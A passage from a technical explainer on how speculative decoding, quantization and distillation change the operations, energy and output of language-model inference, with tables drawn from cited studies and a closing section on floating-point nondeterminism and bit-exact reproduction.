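Longer drafts give diminishing gains in speed, because the average yield per round cannot exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 2.5 tokens at an acceptance rate of 0.6, while every drafted token adds operations. The factor by which speculative decoding multiplies the operations per token cannot fall below 1, since a round never yields more tokens than the target has processed. Model FLOPs stay the same whatever the draft length, because they exclude the rejected tokens and the draft model.

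### What the operator chooses

Leviathan and colleagues call the acceptance rate a property of the models and the task. The relative speed of the draft model also depends on the hardware and software. The operator chooses how many tokens to draft and which draft model to use, and so also influences the acceptance rate. The user or the application often sets the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

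All of these change the count. Leviathan and colleagues measured the speed of T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, translating English into German. The last column applies their formula, with c taken from the sizes of the two models:

| Draft model | Sampling | Drafted tokens | Acceptance rate | Measured speed | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small (77 million parameters) | greedy | 7 | 0.75 | 3.4× | about 2.2× |
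| T5-small | random | 7 | 0.62 | 2.6× | about 3.1× |
| T5-large (800 million) | greedy | 7 | 0.82 | 1.7× | about 1.9× |

The larger draft model predicted tokens more accurately and wasted fewer operations, but it generated drafts so slowly that the speedup was half as large as with the smaller model. An operator who wants speed would choose the smaller model and accept the extra arithmetic.

The number of tokens each pass yields depends about as much on the text as on the models. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, tested drafters that their chip company, Exstill, had trained for five large open models. With six drafted tokens, each pass yielded 4.3 to 5.2 tokens on school mathematics problems but only 2.9 to 3.9 on two sets of general chat prompts. For Kimi K3, one of the five, the yields were 4.96 and 2.90, so the target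 processed 1.4 tokens per output token in mathematics and 2.4 in chat. Training the drafter for its target also helped. For Qwen3-Next, Exstill's drafter averaged 4.18 tokens per pass, compared with 3.32 for a general-purpose model of the same size.

The draft model usually performs a small share of the operations, but Qwen3-Next is an exception. It is a mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters, and both of these drafters have 1.7 billion, so c is about 0.57. At 4.18 tokens per pass, speculative decoding multiplies the operations by about 2.5, and the drafter performs a third of the total.

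Some systems draft a tree, with several alternative continuations at each position. The target checks every branch in the same pass and keeps at most one path, so each pass yields more accepted tokens but also discards more. *Make Every Draft Count* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most drafted tokens fail the check, and proposes a way to reuse part of the discarded work. Its draft model predicts its own internal vectors without feeding in the tokens it has chosen, so a wrong token does not spoil the vectors after it, and the software can draw new proposals from them. This reduces the arithmetic spent on drafting, but the target still has to check the new proposals, and checking normally takes more arithmetic than drafting.

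### One pass is not one token

Published figures for speculative decoding may be based on a very different FLOP count. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)*, look for the draft model size that gives the most tokens per FLOP. For a target model with M parameters and a draft model with N, they count 2(M + gN) FLOPs per round. But the target needs 2M FLOPs per token and processes g + 1 tokens per round, so Leviathan and colleagues' method gives 2((g + 1)M + gN).

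The difference turns a cost into a saving. For the example with an acceptance rate of 0.8 and five drafted tokens, a 1,000-token answer from Llama-3-8B comes out as follows, leaving aside attention and the draft model:

| What the count includes | FLOPs | Relative to ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Each target pass, charged as one token | 4.3 × 10¹² | 0.27 |
| Each token of the answer, once (model FLOPs) | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1 |
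| Every token the target processes | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 1.63 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of six, or g + 1. For a draft of 15 tokens, the factor would be 16.

Bozorgkhoo and Molybog checked their predictions against measured times for a 13-billion-parameter model with a single request on one A100, an older NVIDIA chip. The problem doesn't show up in that test because, with one request, a pass takes about as long for six tokens as for one. Their formula is a reasonable stand-in for time under those conditions, and their advice to use a draft model roughly 200 times smaller than the target may well hold for speed. But it doesn't hold for FLOPs, because the number of tokens per FLOP is highest without speculative decoding when every processed token is counted.

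To interpret a FLOP figure for a system with speculative decoding, a reader therefore needs to know whether the target model's FLOPs were counted per pass or per token, and whether the draft model's were included. Whether a rule on computation should count rejected drafts is a separate question.

### More operations, less energy

In *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (October 2026), Ma, Afzal and colleagues measured how speculative decoding affects electricity use. They ran 11 open models with 4 billion to roughly 48 billion parameters on H100 and H200 chips, in batches of 1 to 64 requests. They measured energy with the counter built into the chip's circuit board and compared each run with ordinary decoding of the same model at the same batch size. The main tests used short programming prompts and 512-token answers.

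They tested five drafting schemes, though not every scheme on every model:

- N-gram lookup uses no network. It searches the context for an earlier occurrence of the latest words and copies what followed.
- Multi-token-prediction heads and EAGLE3 add one or a few layers that read the target model's internal vectors and draft one token at a time. The target then checks four to eight tokens per round.
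- DFlash and DSpark are small separate networks that draft a whole block in one go. The target checks 7 or 16 tokens, depending on the version.

For a single request, the best scheme on each model saved between 15% and 77% of the energy used in decoding, with a median of 54%. The savings were smaller in most larger batches:

| Energy saved by the best scheme | 1 request | 8 requests | 16 requests | 64 requests |
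|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B-it | 77% | 62% | 58% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 41% | 37% | 24% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 32% | 48% | 49% | 51% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (mixture of experts) | 22% | 18% | 22% | 15% |
| Median of all models tested | 54% | 41% | 37% | 25% |

These are the best results for each model, and some of the other schemes used more energy than ordinary decoding. N-gram lookup did so on every mixture-of-experts model with a single request, and on all but one of the models reported at a batch of 64. At that batch size, the 16-token version of DFlash also used more energy on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as did EAGLE3 and the 7-token DFlash on Qwen3-14B.

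The target model processed more tokens than it output even when speculative decoding saved energy. With DFlash, Qwen3-4B kept fewer than 3 of the 16 tokens it checked. Even if that count excludes the token the target adds itself, it processed more than four tokens for each one in the answer. On the H100, this setup still used less energy than ordinary decoding at batch sizes up to 16.

The reason is that moving data takes far more energy than calculating with it. Ma and colleagues cite measurements on a related NVIDIA chip of about 93 picojoules to read a byte from memory and 0.5 picojoules for a 16-bit operation. Reading a two-byte weight therefore takes 186 picojoules, and using it for one token takes 1. In ordinary decoding for one user, each weight costs 187 picojoules per token. In the example with six tokens processed and 3.69 kept, it costs 192 picojoules per round, or 52 per token.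 Operations rise by 63% and energy falls by 72%. With many users the weights are already shared, and on these figures the same round would lose energy beyond about 220 of them. (The sum leaves out the KV cache, the draft model and the power a chip draws when idle, so it explains the direction of the effect and not its exact size.)

Batching saves more energy than speculative decoding and adds no extra operations. With ordinary decoding, going from 1 request to 64 cut the energy per token of gemma-4-31B-it from 12.65 joules to 0.52, a factor of 24. A single speculative request used about as much energy per token as an ordinary batch of two to eight. But batching does not make individual answers arrive sooner. Speculative decoding shortened the time between a single user's tokens by a factor of 1.3 to 4.3. For gemma-4-31B-it, that time fell from 33 milliseconds to 8, while no batch size with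 ordinary decoding brought it below 25.

### The same operations on another chip

The H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100, but Ma and colleagues measured it reading memory nearly twice as fast, so it runs out of spare arithmetic capacity at smaller batch sizes. On Qwen3-4B, the 16-token DFlash reached that point at a batch of 32 on the H100 and 16 on the H200, and its energy saving disappeared at about the same batch sizes. The 7-token DSpark still saved energy at a batch of 64 on the H100 but increased energy use at 64 on the H200. Both chips ran the same model and drafter at that batch size, so they processed about the same number of tokens, and whether the extra arithmetic saved energy depended only on the chip.

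The measurements also suggest that speculative decoding does not always add arithmetic. For a single request, drafted tokens can fill rows that an H100 would otherwise have multiplied as padding. Ma and colleagues used hardware counters that include this padded work, and found nearly the same number of operations per byte read for a single request with every drafting scheme as without one. Each pass reads roughly the same weights with or without drafting, so the chip must have performed roughly the same number of operations per pass while producing more tokens. For a single user, operations per output token therefore fall when padding is counted, although they rise when it is excluded. In larger batches, real tokens fill the rows, so drafting increases both counts.

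### Code, conversation and Romansh

Every drafter did worse on real conversations than on code. The drop was largest for a DFlash drafter trained specially for Qwen3-Coder. The target model checked 16 tokens at a time on both, but accepted an average of 5.9 on code and only 2.0 to 3.0 on conversation, so conversation took around twice as many operations per token, or more. At a batch size of 64, this drafter saved 51% of the energy on code but increased energy use on conversation. Across all models, the best energy saving at that batch size was a median of 11 percentage points lower on conversation than on code.

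On conversation, two drafters for the larger dense Gemma models had almost the same number of tokens accepted, about 3.4 per check. The target model checked 16 tokens each time with one drafter and 6 with the other. The 16-token drafter therefore required nearly three times the arithmetic from the target model for the same answer, and it saved less energy at every batch size.

Ma and colleagues then asked the models to continue news articles in English and in Romansh, a language with few speakers that none of the models officially supports. On two mixture-of-experts models, drafting layers trained together with the model kept 81% to 84% of their English yield when the text was in Romansh. Drafters trained afterwards kept 70%, which means 43% more operations per token than in English. Every drafter on these two models used more energy in Romansh than ordinary decoding did. Each combination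 had only 7 to 11 usable answers, but the result is plausible because the training data for the drafters trained afterwards contained no Romansh, while the models had evidently been trained on some.

The energy figures cover only the chip's board, so they understate the energy used by n-gram lookup, which runs its search on the host computer. The prompts were also short. With long contexts, reading the KV caches keeps decoding memory-bound in bigger batches, so speculative decoding may remain useful at larger batch sizes. The results also depend heavily on how the software runs. Production systems usually record the many small jobs in a decoding pass and replay them together. When Ma and colleagues switched this off, ordinary decoding slowed down so much on the mixture-of-experts models that speculative decoding's apparent savings for a single request rose by 19 to 39 percentage points.

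### Drafting for several outcomes at once

In ordinary speculative decoding, the draft model and the target model take turns, each waiting for the other to finish. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (Kumar, Dao and May, 2026) removes most of this waiting by doing still more arithmetic. The draft model runs on its own GPU. While the target checks one draft, the draft model predicts the likely outcomes, meaning how many tokens the target will accept and which token it will add, and writes a new draft for each. If one of the predictions is right, the next draft is ready immediately. If not, the system uses a draft written after the check, or random tokens when the batch is large. The target checks every draft by the usual rule, so its output probabilities stay the same.

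A draft of g tokens has g + 1 possible stopping points. If the system prepares for F different added tokens at each, the draft model processes (g + 1) × F times as many tokens as before. With five drafted tokens and three guesses per stopping point, the draft model does 18 times as much work, and nearly all of it is discarded because only one outcome can occur.

The total rises moderately when the draft model is small. Kumar and colleagues paired a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a 1-billion-parameter drafter, so c is about 0.014. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, the operations per token would rise from 1.65 to about 1.98 times those of ordinary decoding. Averaged over four sets of prompts, the system generated 256 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 55 for ordinary decoding and 162 for their own version of ordinary speculative decoding. It was about 30% faster than the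 fastest existing speculative decoding software they could find, but used five GPUs instead of four. They expect more draft GPUs to speed up larger batches by covering more of the possible outcomes, with diminishing returns.

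## Does a compressed or distilled model do less computation?

Unlike caching and speculative decoding, quantization and distillation change a model's weights. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, so each operation takes less work, but it seldom reduces the number of operations. Distillation produces a smaller model that needs fewer operations per token, but training that model first takes computation. With either technique, the total computation for a task also depends on how many tokens the new model generates, and some compressed models generate far more than the originals.

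### Storing the weights in fewer bits

A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, compared with about 65,000 for a 16-bit number. To fit weights into 4 bits, quantization software usually handles them in groups, often of 128. It divides the range between the smallest and largest weight in the group into 15 equal steps and stores each weight as the number of the nearest step. If the weights run from −0.30 to 0.45, each step is 0.05 and step 6 stands for zero. A weight of 0.17 is stored as step 9, which the chip later turns back into 0.05 × (9 − 6) = 0.15. Storing the step size and the position of zero for each group adds less than 0.2 bits per weight.

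In weight-only quantization, the chip reads the 4-bit weights from memory, converts them to 16-bit numbers and then does the ordinary calculation. The model FLOPs stay at 2N per token, but the conversion adds hardware FLOPs because it takes a subtraction and a multiplication per weight. This doubles the arithmetic in a forward pass with one token and adds less than 2% in a pass with 64.

Quantizing weights from 16 bits to 4 reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic. Llama-3-8B shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4. By the simple model used earlier, an H100 could read it in 1.1 milliseconds instead of 4.1, and arithmetic would become the bottleneck at about 55 tokens per pass instead of 214. From 214 tokens upward, arithmetic is the bottleneck in both formats, so a busy server or a long prefill gains no time. Measured gains are smaller than the model predicts. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*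 (Lian, Krichene et al., 2026) reports 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit ones, at batch sizes from 1 to 16.

Weight-only quantization can even lead an operator to do more arithmetic. A 14-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights uses about half the memory of a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, but needs twice the FLOPs per token. Liu, Sun and colleagues found in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) that larger quantized models offered a better trade-off between accuracy and speed than smaller 16-bit ones. An operator who acts on that finding may well do more operations per token.

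### Multiplying with fewer bits

To speed up the arithmetic itself, the software also has to round the activations, the vectors that the weights multiply. These differ for every token, so the rounding happens during the pass. The chip then multiplies 8-bit numbers by 8-bit numbers, or 4-bit by 4-bit. Each weight still takes two operations per token, but circuits for narrow numbers take up less room, so a chip can hold more of them. NVIDIA (2024) lists 4,096 multiply-and-adds per clock tick at 16 bits, 8,192 at 8 bits and 16,384 at 4 bits for each processing block of its Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, a page of specifications for one of these chips, gives peaks of 2,250, 4,500 and 9,000 trillion operations per second at the same three widths.

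Halving the number of bits also halves the weight data, so the arithmetic and reading the weights both take half as long. The break-even point on a B200 therefore stays near 280 tokens per pass in all three formats. Unlike weight-only quantization, this method also speeds up large batches and long prompts. According to SemiAnalysis, serving in 4 bits instead of 8 nearly doubles throughput per chip.

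The gain from quantization depends on the chip. NVIDIA's list shows no 4-bit arithmetic for the H100's generation, so a model with 4-bit weights and activations has to run in a wider format on those chips. A newer chip can also be slower in some formats. Blackwell Ultra, the B200's successor, performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit floating-point operations per second, according to NVIDIA. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives its peak for 8-bit integers as 319 trillion operations per second, compared with 4,500 trillion for the B200. A model quantized to 8-bit integers would need the same operations on both chips but could run far more slowly on Blackwell Ultra.

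### Replacing multiplications with additions

BitNet, a design for language models, allows each weight only three values: −1, 0 and +1. Multiplying a number by such a weight means keeping it, flipping its sign or skipping it. Krause, Wang and Winterhalder (2026), in *BitHEP*, tried the design on networks for particle physics and worked out the operations. A layer with these ternary weights works in four steps:

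1. The software divides each weight by the average size of the weights in the layer and rounds the result to −1, 0 or +1.
2. For each input vector, it scales the numbers to a fixed range and rounds them to 8-bit integers.
3. For each output, it adds the inputs whose weight is +1 and subtracts those whose weight is −1.
4. It multiplies each sum by a scaling factor to restore the original range, and adds a constant.

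An ordinary layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs takes 2 × 256 × 256 = 131,072 FLOPs. The formulas in *BitHEP* give the ternary version at most 131,841 operations: 65,536 sign operations, 65,280 integer additions and 1,025 floating-point operations. That maximum is slightly higher than the ordinary layer's total, but less than 1% of it is floating-point. The weights also need only about 2 bits each, so reading them takes about an eighth of the usual memory traffic.

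Chips that could take full advantage of this are not in general use. Krause and colleagues note that current GPUs cannot compute efficiently at such low precision. Their own networks did the matrix multiplications with 32- or 64-bit numbers, so their tally describes what suitable hardware would do.

### Three ways of counting

The simplest convention counts every operation equally. Another multiplies each operation by its bit length, so a 16-bit operation counts four times as much as a 4-bit one. The US government rates chips this way for export control, using a measure called total processing performance. The third convention counts only floating-point operations, the literal meaning of "FLOP".

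Here is how the three treat a single token in Llama-3-8B, leaving aside attention and conversions and assuming that every layer uses the same format. (Real systems usually keep some parts at 16 bits.)

| Format | Weights to read | All operations | Weighted by bit length, relative to 16-bit | Floating-point only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 GB | 16 billion | 100% | 16 billion |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic | about 4 GB | 16 billion | 100% | 16 billion |
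| 8-bit floating-point weights and activations | 8 GB | 16 billion | 50% | 16 billion |
| 8-bit integer weights and activations | 8 GB | 16 billion | 50% | almost none |
| 4-bit floating-point weights and activations | about 4 GB | 16 billion | 25% | 16 billion |
| Ternary weights, 8-bit integer activations | about 2 GB | 16 billion | 50% | almost none |

Krause and colleagues used a fourth convention. They estimated that an integer addition costs between a tenth and a thirtieth of a FLOP, chose a tenth to be conservative, and treated sign operations as free. One of their networks, CaloINN, simulates how particles deposit energy in a detector. For one pass through one of its building blocks, their raw counts give these totals:

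| Convention | Original network | Ternary network | Ternary as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every operation equal | 3.12 million | 3.13 million | 100.4% |
| Weighted by bit length (32 for floating-point, 8 for the rest) | 99.9 million | 25.6 million | 26% |
| Integer addition = 0.1 FLOP, sign operation = 0 | 3.12 million | 0.18 million | 6% |
| Floating-point only | 3.12 million | 0.02 million | 0.7% |

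If an integer addition counted as a thirtieth of a FLOP, the 6% would become 2.3%. The ternary network is also a separate model, which Krause and colleagues trained from scratch with rounded weights, and its simulated data were clearly easier to tell from the reference data than the other network's. The 6% is therefore an estimate of the compute a somewhat worse network would use on hardware they did not have.

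The saving was smaller in a transformer trained to classify particle jets. The weighted total for one type of attention block fell only to 41%, because more than a third of its floating-point operations remained. Attention multiplies activations by other activations, and ternary weights don't reduce those operations. The same would hold for a language model with a long context.

Counting only floating-point operations is the weakest of these conventions, because an operator could bring the count close to zero by switching from 8-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers, even though the chip would do just as many multiplications at the same width. Counting all operations equally avoids this problem but hides a fourfold difference in the chip time they need. Weighting operations by bit length tracks chip time more closely, at least on the B200, where multiplying each of the three peak speeds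 by its bit length gives 36,000. Someone estimating operations from chip time could therefore get the weighted figure without knowing the format, while an unweighted estimate could be wrong by a factor of four.

### Longer answers from quantized models

Rounding errors in the weights can change how many tokens a reasoning model writes before it answers. Lian and colleagues compared the length of this reasoning before and after weight-only quantization, on six sets of questions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. They used up to 100 questions from each set. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest step, while the other four adjust the rounding or the weights to limit the damage. The average change in the number of reasoning tokens was:

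| Method | Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | Qwen3-4B, 3 bits | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4 bits | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round to nearest | +43% | – | +43% | – |
| AWQ | +8% | +276% | +14% | +33% |
| GPTQ | +12% | +49% | +4% | +19% |
| HQQ | +6% | +292% | +4% | +60% |
| ParoQuant | +5% | +25% | – | – |

Weight-only quantization leaves the FLOPs per token unchanged, so longer reasoning raises decoding FLOPs at least in proportion. In one of the worst cases, the 3-bit AWQ version of Qwen3-4B averaged 49,609 reasoning tokens on a set of programming problems, compared with 4,692 for the original. Its accuracy also collapsed, so few operators would use it. At 4 bits, reasoning could get longer without any loss of accuracy. The AWQ version used 8% more reasoning tokens than the original and scored 73.2 on average, compared with 72.5.

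These averages give short and long tasks the same weight, which can exaggerate the effect on computation. Rounding to nearest lengthened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by 43% on this measure, but by 29% if we add up the average tokens for the six sets and compare the totals.

Longer answers can cancel the speed gained from quantization. Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds to answer one set of questions with 16-bit weights and 292 seconds with 4-bit weights, although the 4-bit version could produce tokens faster. Lian and colleagues found that when Qwen3-30B-A3B handled 64 requests at a time on an H100, 10% more reasoning cut the number of requests served per second by about 15%.

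Other measurements show less effect from mild quantization. Liu and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that answers got no longer where accuracy had barely dropped, but that small models gave longer answers after aggressive quantization. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports answer lengths close to the original model's with 4-bit weights, and also with 8-bit weights, activations and cache. The studies differ by a few per cent on 4-bit weights. Lian and colleagues' results for individual question sets are noisy, ranging from −7% to +36% for AWQ on Qwen3-4B, but all nine of their 4-bit averages show an increase. A small increase is therefore likely for the models they tested, but there is no good reason to assume it for every model.

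With lower-precision formats, whether quantization reduces computation at all can depend on how operations are counted. When Lotfi and colleagues cut the weights, activations and cache of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, its average reasoning on a set of mathematics problems grew from 5,200 to 8,000 tokens, and it got fewer answers right. The 4-bit model did about 54% more computation per answer if every operation counts the same, but about 62% less if operations are weighted by bit length.

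Part of the extra length comes from models that fail to stop. In the worst case that Lotfi and colleagues examined, a model with 3-bit weights reached the right answer and then abandoned it in 52% of the problems it got wrong. They ran the original and quantized models on identical text and compared their next-token probabilities. These differed least at mathematical symbols and most at words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. Lowering the scores of 50 such tokens shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average, mostly without loss of accuracy. This takes no additional forward passes, so it is a rare serving setting that cuts operations with almost no downside.

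The output length also depends on how the model is quantized. Most methods use a small sample of text, called calibration data, to decide how to round. When Lian and colleagues quantized Qwen3-4B to 3 bits using GPTQ and calibration text from Wikipedia, the model generated about 30,000 reasoning tokens per question. When they calibrated with samples of mathematical reasoning instead, it generated about 12,000 and was right more than twice as often. Two operators could both truthfully report that they serve Qwen3-4B with 3-bit GPTQ weights, even though one uses at least 2.5 times as many FLOPs for decoding.

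Some compressed models fail by writing until they reach the length limit, so the limit alone determines the token count. *STEPQuant* (2026) concerns models that keep a running summary of the text, called a recurrent state. When a Kimi model stored this state uniformly in 4 bits, it wrote an average of more than 63,000 tokens on two sets of competition mathematics problems, close to the limit of 65,536, and got almost nothing right. *STEPQuant*'s method, which varies the precision, kept lengths close to those of the original model.

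### Learning from a larger model

Language models usually begin by learning from existing text, where the training signal at each position is the token that actually comes next. After "She drank a cup of", the text might continue with "tea", and training raises the probability of "tea" at the expense of everything else. A teacher model can supply a richer signal. If it gives "tea" a probability of 0.5, "coffee" 0.3 and "water" 0.2, the student can learn from a single example that all three are reasonable. Training then minimises

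−Σ p(teacher) × log p(student),

summed over all possible next tokens, which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

In another form of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. The answers carry less information per token than the teacher's probabilities, but this method works even when the developer cannot see those probabilities.

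A student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters needs about a tenth of the FLOPs per token. Epoch AI, in a post written with contributors from Google DeepMind, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which had 40% fewer parameters than its teacher, BERT, and kept 97% of its capabilities. Training DistilBERT took 3% of the computation used to train BERT. Epoch AI says a full count of the computation should include training the teacher, running it to produce the training signal, and training the student. Running the teacher can be a large share. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating training text with other models came to about 25% of the pre-training computation, although Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.

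### When does the student pay for itself?

Suppose a developer has a teacher with 70 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion that has already had its general training. The teacher writes 10 billion tokens, and the student trains on them once:

teacher's writing: 2 × 70 billion × 10 billion = 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs

student's training: 6 × 7 billion × 10 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs

The total is about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Afterwards each served token takes 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs instead of 1.4 × 10¹¹, which saves 1.26 × 10¹¹. The savings equal the total after about 14 billion tokens, counting both prompt and answer tokens, and a popular service would process that many quickly. Fourteen billion tokens is roughly six times the number processed for the 43 developers in Zhu and colleagues' logs of coding agents over nine months.

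In general, for a teacher with T parameters, a student with S parameters and D tokens of teacher's text, the break-even point is

D × (T + 3S) / (T − S) served tokens.

For a very small student, this is little more than D, because generating the teacher's text takes almost all the compute. For a student half the teacher's size, it is 5D, or 50 billion tokens in this example. If the teacher only supplies probabilities for existing text, the FLOPs stay the same but the work takes much less time, because the teacher can process the tokens in parallel, as it would those in a prompt.

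The answer depends far more on what the calculation includes. The last two rows assume that both models were pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens:

| What the developer counts | FLOPs | Served tokens to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's writing and student's training on it | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 14 billion |
| The same, but discarding three of every four tokens the teacher writes | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 48 billion |
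| First row plus the student's pre-training | 6.3 × 10²³ | 5 trillion |
| First row plus the pre-training of both models | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 55 trillion |

The third row makes sense if the developer built the student only for this purpose. The fourth row is harder to defend when the teacher also serves other users or teaches other students, since part of the teacher's compute should then be assigned to each of them, and there is no arithmetic rule for dividing it.

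These figures all hold only if the student's answers are as long as the teacher's. If a student has a tenth of the teacher's parameters but writes ten times as many tokens, it saves no computation, however long the service runs.

### A small student that reasons or a larger one that answers directly

*Scale or Reason?*, by Boizard and colleagues, tests how much this matters. The teacher was Qwen3-235B-A22B, which can run with or without reasoning, and it answered the same 1.3 million general prompts both ways. The students were Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. The researchers trained one version of each student on the direct answers and another on the answers with the reasoning written out first. Because the teacher and the prompts were the same, any difference between the two versions comes from the style of the answers.

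At equal size, the reasoning version usually scored higher:

| Student | Open-ended maths, direct | Open-ended maths, reasoning | General multiple choice, direct | General multiple choice, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

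The 3-billion-parameter reasoning student beat the 14-billion-parameter direct student in open-ended maths. However, reasoning students wrote about seven times as much on open-ended tasks as direct students that used similar inference compute. At that ratio, the smaller model would use about 1.5 times as many FLOPs as the larger one to generate an answer.

Multiple-choice questions favoured direct answers more strongly, because reasoning made the output 10 to 15 times as long. On a set of multiple-choice programming questions, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning student needed about ten times the inference FLOPs of a 7-billion-parameter direct student with a similar score. At equal inference FLOPs, reasoning was competitive mainly on open-ended tasks, where it did better than direct answering for students with at least 7 billion parameters. The format of the questions mattered much more than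 their subject. In law, programming and physics, too, reasoning students did better on open-ended questions than on multiple choice for the same computation.

Small reasoning student models used many FLOPs partly because they were often wrong, and wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones at every size. Cutting off long answers lowered accuracy along with FLOPs. Heavily quantized models also make more mistakes, which may explain some of the extra length of their answers. That cannot explain the cases where answers got longer and accuracy held.

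Direct answers had a clearer advantage in training. On general multiple-choice tasks, a 7-billion-parameter direct student took a fifth of the training FLOPs of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning student with similar accuracy. On open-ended maths, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning student took 1.6 times as many training FLOPs as the direct student. The paper is less consistent about larger models. According to one passage, no reasoning student matches a direct one at equal training FLOPs, but according to another, reasoning students with 7 billion parameters or more do on open-ended tasks.

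The formulas in *Scale or Reason?* cover only the student's own passes. The teacher has 22 billion active parameters and uses about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs to generate each token, slightly more than it takes to train a 7-billion-parameter student on that token. Counting the teacher's FLOPs as well would widen the fivefold gap on multiple-choice tasks to about eightfold, because reasoning examples contain many more tokens.

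The study tested only students of up to 14 billion parameters that learned from a teacher's answers, so its results may not hold for larger models or for models trained by trial and error. But Boizard and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a different teacher, Nemotron-Super-49B, and students from Google's Gemma 3 family, and found the same pattern.

They also trained students on shuffled mixtures of direct and reasoning examples. With 25% to 50% reasoning examples, the students got better at mathematics and still gave short answers. Above 50%, they used long reasoning almost every time, and their answers became about as long as those of students trained only on reasoning. The training mixture can therefore make one student use several times as many FLOPs per answer as another with the same teacher, parameter count and FLOPs per token.

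## Do the cheaper methods give the same output?

The answer depends on how strict the comparison is. Four standards are in use:

- **Identical bits.** The model computes exactly the same logits, the scores that it gives to all possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities.
- **Identical tokens.** The text is the same, although the logits may differ slightly.
- **Identical probability distribution.** Every possible answer is as likely as before, although two runs with random sampling may give different texts.
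- **Equal success on the task.** The answers are right equally often, whatever their wording or length.

| Technique | Same bits | Same tokens (greedy decoding) | Same probabilities | Equal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix caching | Not in most default software | Until a near-tie | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes |
| Speculative decoding | Not in most default software | Until a near-tie | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes |
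| Position-independent caching | No | Not reliably | Approximately | Depends on how much the server recomputes |
| 8-bit quantization | No | Not for long | Approximately | Nearly, in most tests |
| 4-bit quantization | No | No | No | Depends on method, model and task |
| Distillation | No | No | No | On some tasks |

### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the chip rounds as it adds, and the total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose the chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

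Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is typically a sum of thousands of products. The order of addition depends on:

- **The batch size.** In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums by itself. In a small one, some cores would stand idle, so the software often splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end.
- **The kernel,** which is the program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the chip. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same operation and choose between them by the shape of the input. A new version of the library may choose differently.
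- **The chip.** Its matrix circuits add products in small groups, and the size of the groups is built into the silicon. NVIDIA's A100 adds eight 16-bit products at a time to a running total.

A user can therefore get different answers to the same prompt even under greedy decoding. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B 1,000 times and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

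According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause of such differences is varying server load, which changes the batch size. People often blame cores that finish in a random order, but the kernels that language models normally use give the same bits every time they run on the same input.

### Reproducing every bit

If rounding is predictable, an inspector could check a data centre's computation by running it again. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this with unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running language models. The tests ran on rented NVIDIA chips, typically with sequences of about 10,000 tokens. They compared token probabilities and, for Transformers, keys and some of the model's internal vectors. In the decoding tests, every run received the same tokens, so an early difference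 in the text could not cause later ones.

Cankaya's results were identical to the last bit as long as five things stayed fixed: the chip model, the software versions, the quantization format and its kernel, the way the model was split across chips, and the batch size. Two A100 cards from different cloud companies gave the same bits. The number of other requests in a batch could change the results, but their content never did. In prefill, the number also had no effect for sequences longer than about 4,000 tokens.

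A few models with integer weights gave different bits from run to run. Cankaya traced this to kernels that convert the integers back to floating-point numbers and let the cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. For example, a GPTQ version of Qwen3-8B was reproducible with one of vLLM's kernels but not with another. Such kernels have become rare.

Cankaya also gives a rough ranking of what makes results diverge, from the largest effect to the smallest:

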